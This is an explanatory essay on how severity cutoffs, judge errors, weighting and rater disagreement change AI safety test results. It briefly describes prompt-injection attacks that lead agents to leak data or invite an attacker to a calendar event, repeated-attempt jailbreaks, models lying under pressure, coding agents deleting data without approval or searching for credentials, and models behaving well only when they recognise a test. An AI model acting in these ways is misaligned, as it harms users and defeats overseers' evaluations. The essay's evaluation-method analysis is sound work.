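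Judges can also rate harm too low. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 AI models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes and avoided the top of the scale. With such judges, counting only top scores, as in the 1.3% result above, could miss content that people would rate as extremely harmful.

The usual checks on a judge can overlook these problems. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares many combinations of model, prompt and scale. When the judges rated toxicity from 1 to 7, the typical error was more than half a point in 97% of the designs. But the average score was off by more than 0.2 points in only 20% of them, because high and low errors largely cancelled out. Errors like these can distort a count of outputs above a cutoff more than they distort an average score. High agreement among judges doesn't rule out problems with the scale either. In *Rating the Raters* (2026),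 AI models agreed well on most questions about hateful content, even though a statistical analysis found some steps of the rating scales out of order. Moving a cutoff by one such step may not make a test consistently stricter or more lenient.

Training can improve calibration. In *BingoGuard* (2025), GPT-4o had an F1 score of 54 when it sorted responses into severity levels, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored about 24 points higher. Clearer levels may help more. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for AI agents with levels based on what the agent did, such as sending data to an outsider. A program worked out the correct level from the agent's actions, and three leading AI models each matched it more than 85% of the time. They still tended to score slightly too high and often missed cases in which a later step made the harm worse. It is easier to establish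 whether an agent sent an email than whether gore is "moderately" detailed, but many harms in text involve no action that can be checked this way.

### Correcting the observed rate

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the earlier example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval. The testers estimate both error rates from a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

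The sample may need to be large. Suppose people label 200 acceptable outputs and the judge wrongly flags four of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 5%. The corrected defect rate in the example would be 2.3% if the false-positive rate were 0.8%, and negative if it were above 2.88%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge flags defective outputs hardly more often than acceptable ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

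The sample also has to resemble the outputs in the test. In the MLCommons benchmark, which covered eight open-weight models, Maple and colleagues reported unsafe-response rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. They also reported that their judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. These figures can't all come from the same outputs, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. Applying the correction would give true rates of about −59% and −42%, which are impossible.

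This is probably because the researchers measured the judge's errors on a separate set of 859 responses, which a different group of 12 systems gave to only 15 prompts like the benchmark's. Those responses may have been much harder to judge than the benchmark's typical response. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each system relative to a reference system instead.

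A judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less accurate on another's. It is safest to have people label a random sample of the outputs that produced the rate, including some that the judge passed. Testers with a small budget could label a larger share of the outputs near the cutoff, as long as they adjust for this when they calculate the error rates.

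## Can the cutoff change which system looks safer?

The cutoff can change which system looks safer if the two systems' exceedance curves cross. An exceedance curve shows the share of a system's outputs above each possible cutoff. If the curves cross, each system looks safer at some cutoffs, so the ranking depends on which cutoff the testers choose. If one system's curve is below the other's everywhere, that system looks safer at every cutoff.

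Suppose System A has a rival, System B, which also produced 1,000 outputs from the same prompts. The same judge scored both.

| Severity score | Outputs, A | Outputs, B | Share above this score, A | Share above this score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 860 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
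| 6 | 6 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0% | 0% |

B looks safer at the default cutoff of 3, with a defect rate of 3% to A's 5%, but A looks safer at a cutoff of 5, with 0.8% to B's 1.6%. The order changes because B's failures tend to be more severe. Of its 30 defects at the default cutoff, 16 scored 6 or 7, compared with 8 of A's 50. A company that wants few of its users to see threats or gore might reasonably choose B, while one that worries mainly about terrorist propaganda might choose A.

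A model that refuses almost every harmful request but complies fully once someone gets past the refusal could have a curve like B's. A model that often gives vague or partial help could have one like A's.

Statisticians call the non-crossing condition first-order stochastic dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) tests for it in the toxicity of language models' responses to about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Some of these tests are relaxed to allow a small crossing. The paper tries three tolerances, so a tester who uses the relaxed tests has one more threshold to choose.

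### Rankings that survive a change of cutoff

In some real comparisons, the same system looks safer at every cutoff the testers reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks reconstructed from OpenAI employees' work. An AI monitor rated the severity of misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without approval, from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher and Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Astra also received fewer flags at severity 1 or 2, on 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol.

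OpenAI's overall figures combine severities 1 and 2, so readers can't compare the models at a cutoff between those scores. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so a ranking that holds overall can still fail for one kind of harm.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) collected 52,272 human ratings of how four models responded to attacks in English and Spanish, on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). They counted any rating above 1 as a successful attack, the strictest possible cutoff, and also analysed the full ratings.

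| Model | Attack success rate | Odds of a higher harm rating, relative to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 1.30 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.4% | 6.68 |
| Pixtral Large | 41.2% | 9.61 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the statistical model behind the last column could not have shown the order changing with the cutoff, because it assumes that the odds ratio between two AI models is the same at every cutoff. The language of the test did change the ranking. Pixtral Large had the highest attack success rate in English, and Qwen Omni had the highest in Spanish.

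### Fewer failures or milder ones

Developers sometimes argue that a model with more failures is no less safe, because the extra failures are mild. Yuan and colleagues argued this about the training method that accompanied OpenAI's policy change. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to give whatever help was safe, which OpenAI calls safe completion. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often.

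An AI judge rated the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. Across malicious requests of all kinds, high-severity harm made up a smaller share of the safe-completion version's unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that its additional failures on illicit requests were "likely lower-severity harms".

If they are right, the curves for those requests may cross. The refusal-trained version would look safer if every violation counts, while the safe-completion version would look safer if only serious ones do. The explanation is plausible, but the published severity results don't separate illicit requests from the rest. Illicit requests made up about two thirds of the whole test, so they probably strongly influenced the combined result.

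The team's comparison of two released models, GPT-5 and the older o3, had a clearer result. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers in total.

The 14.7% and 42.7% are shares of the unsafe answers only, and a developer can lower such a share by making a model worse. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers, of which 40 are severe. If it then gives another 100 mildly unsafe answers, the severe share falls from 40% to 20%, although there are still 40 severe answers. For their main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also published severity as a share of all answers, which avoids this problem. By that measure, safe completion still reduced the more severe harms.

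Google has explained higher violation rates in a similar way. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of +0.11% in a multilingual safety test, with the note "non-egregious". The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that people who reviewed the flagged content found the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. In effect, Google applied a second, higher cutoff to the cases that made the new model look worse.

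Checking whether violations were egregious is sensible, but the check should apply to improvements as well as regressions. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also lists a 0.33% improvement on image-to-text safety, without a note on whether the avoided violations were egregious. To tell whether a new model is safer at the higher cutoff, a reader needs the number of egregious outputs from both the old and new models.

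### A defence that may have made the worst outcomes more common

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* contains the counts needed to draw both curves. The study tested AI agents that could use email, a calendar and stored files, and an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agents read. One defence, spotlighting, marks such material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 40%.

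The study also graded each episode from L0 to L6 by the worst thing the agent did. Adding up the published counts from L6 down gives the number of episodes, out of 50, at or above each level.

| Worst outcome | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| L3 or higher (at least an irreversible change to the user's own data) | 35 | 31 |
| L4 or higher (at least an effect on another party or shared data) | 31 | 27 |
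| L5 or higher (at least new access for another party) | 1 | 3 |
| L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions) | 1 | 2 |

The curves cross between L4 and L5. A tester who counts L4 and above would recommend spotlighting, and one who counts only L5 and L6 would reject it.

A rise from one severe episode to three is too small to support the study's conclusion that the attacks spotlighting failed to stop became more dangerous. If spotlighting had no effect on severe outcomes, chance would split four such episodes at least this unevenly about 62% of the time. The drop in successful attacks from 24 episodes to 20 could also be due to chance. The other three models resisted every attack with and without spotlighting, so the crossing depends on four episodes from one model. The study acknowledges that its estimates for the highest severity levels rest on few episodes.

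A different defence in the same study produced curves that don't cross. It removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, and cut the number of episodes at L4 from 24 to 1, out of 55. No episode went above L4, with or without the defence, so any cutoff that separates the two conditions favours the defence. The benchmark's own pass-or-fail check looked only for an email, so it missed the remaining episode and gave an attack success rate of 0%. In that episode, the agent could no longer email the attacker, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead. A better cutoff would not have caught this, because the fault was in another part of the defect definition.

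### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity means that the tests measure those quantities accurately. The same conditions make sense for defect rates.

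The researchers illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If doctors compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Comparing one system's outputs above a severity cutoff of 3 with another's above a cutoff of 5 is the same kind of mistake.

Differences in the number of attempts are easier to miss. In an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation could draw on 392 responses to each request, while GCG had a single response. If each response has probability p of being harmful and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in K attempts is

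1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88%, although with a different judge.

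Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw the ranking of two attacks reverse when they changed the number of attempts allowed. They tested both attacks on the model Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. One attack, which repeatedly rewrites a request, could generate up to 25 responses, while the other, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, got one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When both attacks could generate at most five responses, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. They don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

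Two results for the same model can also be mistaken for a crossing. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content in ChatGPT as GPT-5.5. On internal coding tasks, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. The two measures cover different behaviour in different products, so they don't belong on a single curve.

Measurement validity can fail even when two tests are identical, because a judge may make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. If the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately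 for each system.

They also cite an attack that worked better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to one judge and better on Claude Haiku according to another. Wan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal.

Neither condition settles which cutoff to use. Systems A and B received the same prompts, and even if the judge made no mistakes, B would be safer at a cutoff of 3 and A at a cutoff of 5. Both comparisons would be coherent and valid, but they use different definitions of "safer". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a definition can be precise and still useless, such as one that treats any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. No cutoff on Microsoft's scale is that arbitrary, but accurate measurement can't show which of two sensible definitions is better.

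### Weighting outputs by severity

Testers could drop the cutoff and give each output a weight that depends on its severity. The result for a system is then its average weight:

weighted score = (sum of the weights of all outputs) ÷ (number of outputs)

The simplest weight is the severity score itself. System A then averages 0.66 and System B 0.35, so B looks safer. With these linear weights, one output that scored 7 counts as much as seven that scored 1. Few people would accept that if the 7 were terrorist propaganda and the 1s were informational mentions of violence.

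If the weight instead triples at each level, a score of 0 still gets no weight, a score of 1 gets 3, a score of 2 gets 9, and so on up to 2,187 for a score of 7. A then averages 16.5 and B 25.0, so A looks safer. If the weight only doubles at each level, B looks safer again, averaging 2.2 to A's 2.5.

The ranking changes when each severity level is weighted about 2.2 times as heavily as the one below it, which makes an output that scored 7 about 100 times as bad as one that scored 1. Someone who thinks the real ratio is higher should prefer A, and someone who thinks it is lower should prefer B. The severity scale can't settle this because it puts outputs in order without measuring the distance between them, so whoever chooses the weights now makes the value judgment that was previously made in choosing the cutoff.

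Weights and cutoffs are closely related. If w(s) is the weight for a score of s, with w(0) = 0, then

weighted score = [w(1) − w(0)] × E(0) + [w(2) − w(1)] × E(1) + … + [w(7) − w(6)] × E(6)

where E is the exceedance curve. A weighted score therefore combines the defect rates at all seven cutoffs, and the weights determine how much each one counts. With linear weights they count equally. For System A, 30% + 18% + 10% + 5% + 2% + 0.8% + 0.2% = 66%, which is the average of 0.66. An ordinary defect rate is the special case in which every output above the cutoff gets a weight of 1 and every other output gets 0.

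So if two curves don't cross, no set of weights that rises with severity can reverse the ranking. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* also uses tests for a weaker condition, second-order dominance. Applied to harm, this condition requires only that the ranking be the same under every weighting in which each extra point of severity adds at least as much weight as the point before. A and B fail this condition too, because the linear and tripling weights are both of this kind but give opposite rankings.

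In the human ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected, GPT-5 looked safer than o3 with or without a cutoff. Reviewers rated answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) without seeing OpenAI's policy. GPT-5 averaged 2.59 and o3 averaged 2.46, with each step on the scale given equal weight. When the researchers used a cutoff and counted ratings of 2 or 3 as safe, GPT-5 led by 90% to 85%. It also received half as many ratings of 0. Because GPT-5 did better on all three measures, the researchers could rank the models without deciding how much worse a 0 is than a 1.

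A practical drawback of steep weights is that a few small scoring errors can reverse the ranking. With weights that triple, the seven of System B's 1,000 outputs that scored 7 account for 61% of its total. If the judge had given six of them a 6 instead, B's average would fall to 16.2, slightly below A's.

### Publishing the whole curve

Testers can avoid choosing a cutoff or weights by publishing the full exceedance curve, for which a table of eight counts per system is enough. Readers can then apply their own cutoff or weights and see whether the ranking depends on them. Publishing the curve seems better than publishing one rate, at least for readers with the time and knowledge to use it.

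Curves are harder to read than single percentages. With Microsoft's four harm categories, comparing two systems would involve eight curves instead of eight percentages, and some pairs of curves might cross. A manager who asks which system is safer would often be told that it depends on the harm and on how much worse a severity of 6 is than a 4. Somebody still has to make that judgment before choosing a system, but seeing the curves makes it harder to do so without realizing it.

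The curve is also least certain at high cutoffs, where a crossing may matter most. Above a cutoff of 5, System A has 8 outputs and System B has 16. If both systems were equally likely to produce such outputs, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. At the default cutoff, where the counts are 50 and 30, the corresponding figure is about 3%. Testers would need roughly 3,000 outputs from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.8% and 1.6%. A published curve should therefore include the counts, or at least show the uncertainty at each cutoff.

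The curve still depends on the value judgments in the scale itself. On the scale for AI agents, permanently deleting a user's own file is L3 and sending an unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider is L4. A user who has lost the only copy of a thesis might rank the deletion as more severe, and reversing the order would change the curve.

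## Is there a correct cutoff?

No severity cutoff is correct for every use of an AI system. One cutoff can suit a particular use better than another, but someone first has to decide what counts as harm in that use and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Even people who knew exactly how a moderately gory output would affect its readers could disagree about whether it is acceptable. Testers also often can't tell whether a borderline output would hurt anyone, but they have to label it anyway. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone can make that kind of decision on the facts alone.

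### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their technical work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want much stronger evidence for the first.

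Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In a safety test, the hypothesis is that an output is harmful. Counting the output as a defect risks a false alarm, and passing it risks missing a real harm. With the same judge, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it very probable, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a physician treating a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the batch for everybody, the decision will be wrong for one of them. This is true even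 if the scientist applies the physician's standard, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he called the objection one of the weightiest difficulties for this view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal. Rudner seems right that somebody has to settle on a figure. Still, reporting a probability instead of a verdict lets the physician and the vet make different decisions.

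Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk to machine learning, using a competition to predict people's life outcomes in which the models scored poorly. According to the paper, wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy could harm the people whom algorithmic policies are supposed to help.

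### Three readings of the same rat livers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised a more practical problem for Jeffrey. Before scientists can report a probability, they have to classify their data, and in borderline cases they have to choose which mistakes they would rather make. The people who later use the probability never see those choices.

Douglas's example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. In 1980 a pathologist reread the female rats' slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 a team of seven reread them for the paper industry. The table, based on figures Douglas reproduces, shows how many rats had liver tumours according to each reading.

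| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At a dose of 10, the 1980 reading found three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 reading. Pathologists had adopted a new classification system between the two readings, which may explain much of the difference. But the seven experts disagreed on how to apply the new system and settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

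A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to understate the danger to the public, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose unnecessary costs on industry. Douglas considers whether hiding the dose from the pathologists would solve this. It can help, because a general tendency to over- or under-count then affects dosed and undosed rats alike. But it could not have worked fully here, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

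All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, so the evidence that dioxin was harmful at those doses did not depend on who read the slides. But the size of the effect varied between readings. At a dose of 10, the tumour rate exceeded the rate in undosed rats by 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading and by 16 in the 1990 reading. A regulator needs to know the size of the effect, as well as its direction, to set a numerical limit.

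### Does publishing the whole curve avoid the choice?

Jeffrey's argument supports publishing the exceedance curve. A testing team can't know every product that will use a model. If it publishes only the rate above 3, it has in effect made one decision for both the physician and the vet. With the curve, the maker of a children's tutor can read off the rate above 1, and the maker of a tool for crime writers the rate above 5.

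But an exceedance curve does not contain the probabilities that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report. A severity score of 4 means the judge considered the output moderately severe. It doesn't give the probability that the output would harm a reader, which a deployer needs in order to weigh the possible mistakes.

Douglas's objection applies to the curve too. Publishing it lets readers choose the cutoff, but the tester still controls how outputs are scored, and every borderline score involves a choice like the pathologists'. If the tester told the person or model doing the scoring to give the lower score whenever in doubt, the curve would be lower, and readers could not tell this from the curve alone. They would need the scoring instructions and preferably some of the borderline outputs.

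### Calculating a cutoff from the costs of mistakes

Testers can calculate where to set the cutoff if they can estimate the probability of harm and the losses from mistakes. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, C the loss from a false alarm and L the loss from a missed harm, with no loss from a correct label.

If the tester counts the output as harmful, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the label is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the tester lets it pass, the expected cost is p × L. Counting it as harmful is cheaper when

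(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 probability of harm. The tester should then count an output as harmful even if it is 85% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001) sets out the general rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and points out that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio matters, so the cutoff stays the same if both errors become twice as bad. How bad they are need not be measured in money.

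The rule also works backwards, from a person's threshold to how bad they consider one mistake relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The method calculates how useful a medical test would be at a range of such thresholds and plots the results as a curve. This is a good precedent for publishing safety results at every cutoff, and it goes further than an exceedance curve because it takes into account how bad each kind of mistake is.

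To turn the rule into a severity cutoff, testers need to know how often outputs with each score are harmful. Suppose reviewers checked samples of System A's outputs and judged that 5% of those scoring 2 were harmful, 15% of those scoring 3, 45% of those scoring 4 and 80% of those scoring 5, with lower shares for scores of 0 and 1 and higher shares for 6 and 7. The best cutoff then depends on how bad each kind of error is.

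| A missed harm compared with a false alarm | Count an output if its probability of harm is above | Resulting severity cutoff | System A's defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 | 4 | 2% |
| 3 times as bad | 0.25 | 3 | 5% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.1 | 2 | 10% |

With these figures, Microsoft's default cutoff of 3 would be right for anyone who thinks a missed harm is between about 1.2 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A tester who thinks it is nine times as bad and still uses the default is making a mistake. So there can be a correct cutoff once people have settled what counts as harm and how bad each kind of error is.

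The calculation can't supply that definition, because the reviewers needed one before they could call 15% of outputs harmful. It also weights every missed harm equally, however severe the output. Errors also have different effects in a test than in a running product. A false alarm in a test may waste a developer's time or delay a release, while one in a filter deprives a user of a harmless answer. A company could therefore have good reasons to set its severity cutoff and its filter threshold at different scores.

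Statistical convenience can lead testers to choose a lower cutoff. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test with no failures is much better at distinguishing between two possible harm rates when both are fairly high. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which flags borderline outputs, raises the harm rate and can make a test informative again. But the evidence would then be about a broader class of outputs, including milder ones, and not specifically about the rare, extreme outputs that may worry a tester.

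### Should deployers choose their own cutoff?

The consequences of a cutoff that is too strict or too lenient depend on the product. If a tool for crime writers treats a stabbing scene as harmful, it fails at its main job, while an adult who reads an unexpectedly gory paragraph probably loses little. A children's tutor can usually explain a battle without the gore, and a frightening answer could upset a nine-year-old. The first and last rows of the table might suit these two products. The deployer tends to know its users better than the company that wrote the severity scale.

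Jeffrey's case against one strict standard also applies here. If everybody had to use the tutor's cutoff of 2, the crime-writing tool's defect rate would include outputs that scored 3, of which 85% were harmless. Its developers might then train it to avoid scenes its users want.

Unlike the physician, who is supposed to decide in the child's interest, a deployer has interests of its own, and the person harmed may not be a customer. If a man uses a chatbot to write threats to his former partner, she is harmed without ever having used the product. The deployer may count only the part of L that it pays for, such as complaints, lawsuits and lost customers.

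Suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but the deployer bears only a third of the damage. To the deployer, a miss is only three times as bad. Even with accurate data and a correct calculation, it would choose a cutoff of 3 and report a defect rate of 5%, whereas counting all the damage would give a cutoff of 2 and a rate of 10%.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses limits on the overall risk from the most advanced models. It suggests that such limits may help align companies' conduct with society's concerns and prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but acknowledges that setting them involves "thorny normative trade-offs". Taking the decision away from deployers can bring in people whose interests they would leave out, but it does not make the decision more factual.

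The case for letting deployers choose the cutoff seems good when the likely harm falls on adults who chose the product and can stop using it, as with gore in fiction. It is much weaker for threats, harassment or instructions for weapons, where most of the harm falls on others. Children are a harder case because they use the tutor, but a school or parent usually chose it for them. These concerns don't justify stopping a deployer from choosing a stricter cutoff than others require, although users would have to put up with any extra refusals.

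### Raters draw the line in different places

Testers can represent the people affected by asking them to rate outputs, but the result then depends on whom they ask. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group in the United States rate 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the answers of 104 people who each rated all of them. Safety experts also labelled every conversation. The experts and the majority of the group disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did.

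Replacing the majority's verdict with the experts' would therefore raise the share of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because these conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. It is unclear who was right. The experts helped write the rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that the public overlooked, or enforced rules that the public doesn't care about.

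Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the geographical background of their raters. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a worldwide survey of values. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after accounting for characteristics such as age and gender. They estimate that if ratings ignored culture, about 10% of the items would probably pass as safe even though people from some cultures would consider them unsafe.

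These differences do not mean that each country or group has its own agreed cutoff. In the same study, culture and demographics each accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, on average. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But the raters' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in scores, while the features of the prompts explained 27%. A tester who added a few people from each group would therefore mostly be adding individuals who disagree with one another.

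Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about prompts in the middle-to-high part of the harm range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts, so people would probably agree more about a typical set. But borderline prompts matter most when setting a severity cutoff, because almost any cutoff would pass a question about the weather and fail a request for help with child trafficking.

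The wording of the question can matter too. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters how harmful an AI-generated image was to them and, separately, how harmful other people would find it. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also asked about both and found that women gave higher average scores than men on each question, and that the gap between the two answers was larger for men. If a test asks only one of these questions, the choice could change both the defect rate and the apparent disagreement between groups.

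Testers still have to combine the ratings into one label. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. If a slur targets a group that makes up 10% of the raters, every rater in that group could object and still be outvoted. If a single objection were enough to fail an output, almost any output might fail with 100 raters. Testers have to choose what share of raters must object, and that choice also depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed harms.

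AI models can't yet replace the raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that the models they tested did not reliably reproduce the judgments of people from different cultures. But models trained for the task could identify items those people were likely to disagree on, so a team with a small budget could use them to decide which outputs to show to a wider range of raters.

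## How does the cutoff affect the decision to deploy?

An organisation that bases a release decision on a defect rate has to choose both a severity cutoff c and an acceptance limit L. A system passes if

E(c) ≤ L

where E is its exceedance curve. Two companies could therefore run the same test on Systems A and B, the invented systems whose curves cross, and release different ones.

| Release rule | System A | System B | Released |
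|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of outputs above a score of 3 | 5%, fails | 3%, passes | Only B |
| At most 1% of outputs above a score of 5 | 0.8%, passes | 1.6%, fails | Only A |

System A meets the 1% limit but fails the 4% limit, even though 1% sounds stricter, because the 1% limit excludes everything in the Medium band.

### xAI's limits of 1 in 2 and 1 in 20

In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published two numerical limits for deployment in its *Risk Management Framework*. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

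In MASK, testers first question a model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. In one scenario, the model works in marketing for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers count a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them. MASK has no severity scale, so this rule serves as the cutoff, and if the model dodges the tourist's question, they don't count it as a lie.

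Critics called the 50% limit far too lenient. They also argued that MASK has little to do with loss of control, the risk xAI meant the limit to address. A model that lies under instructions to promote a zoo is not necessarily pursuing its own aims, and a model with hidden aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Both objections seem right, and xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may act differently when they can tell they are being tested.

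The limit on restricted questions sounds stricter, but the framework did not say whether it applied to jailbreaks. People can also reword a question and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company argued that this raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It also pointed out that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. These may be good reasons, but the framework's limit had no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the same card that people can use this one for general chat.

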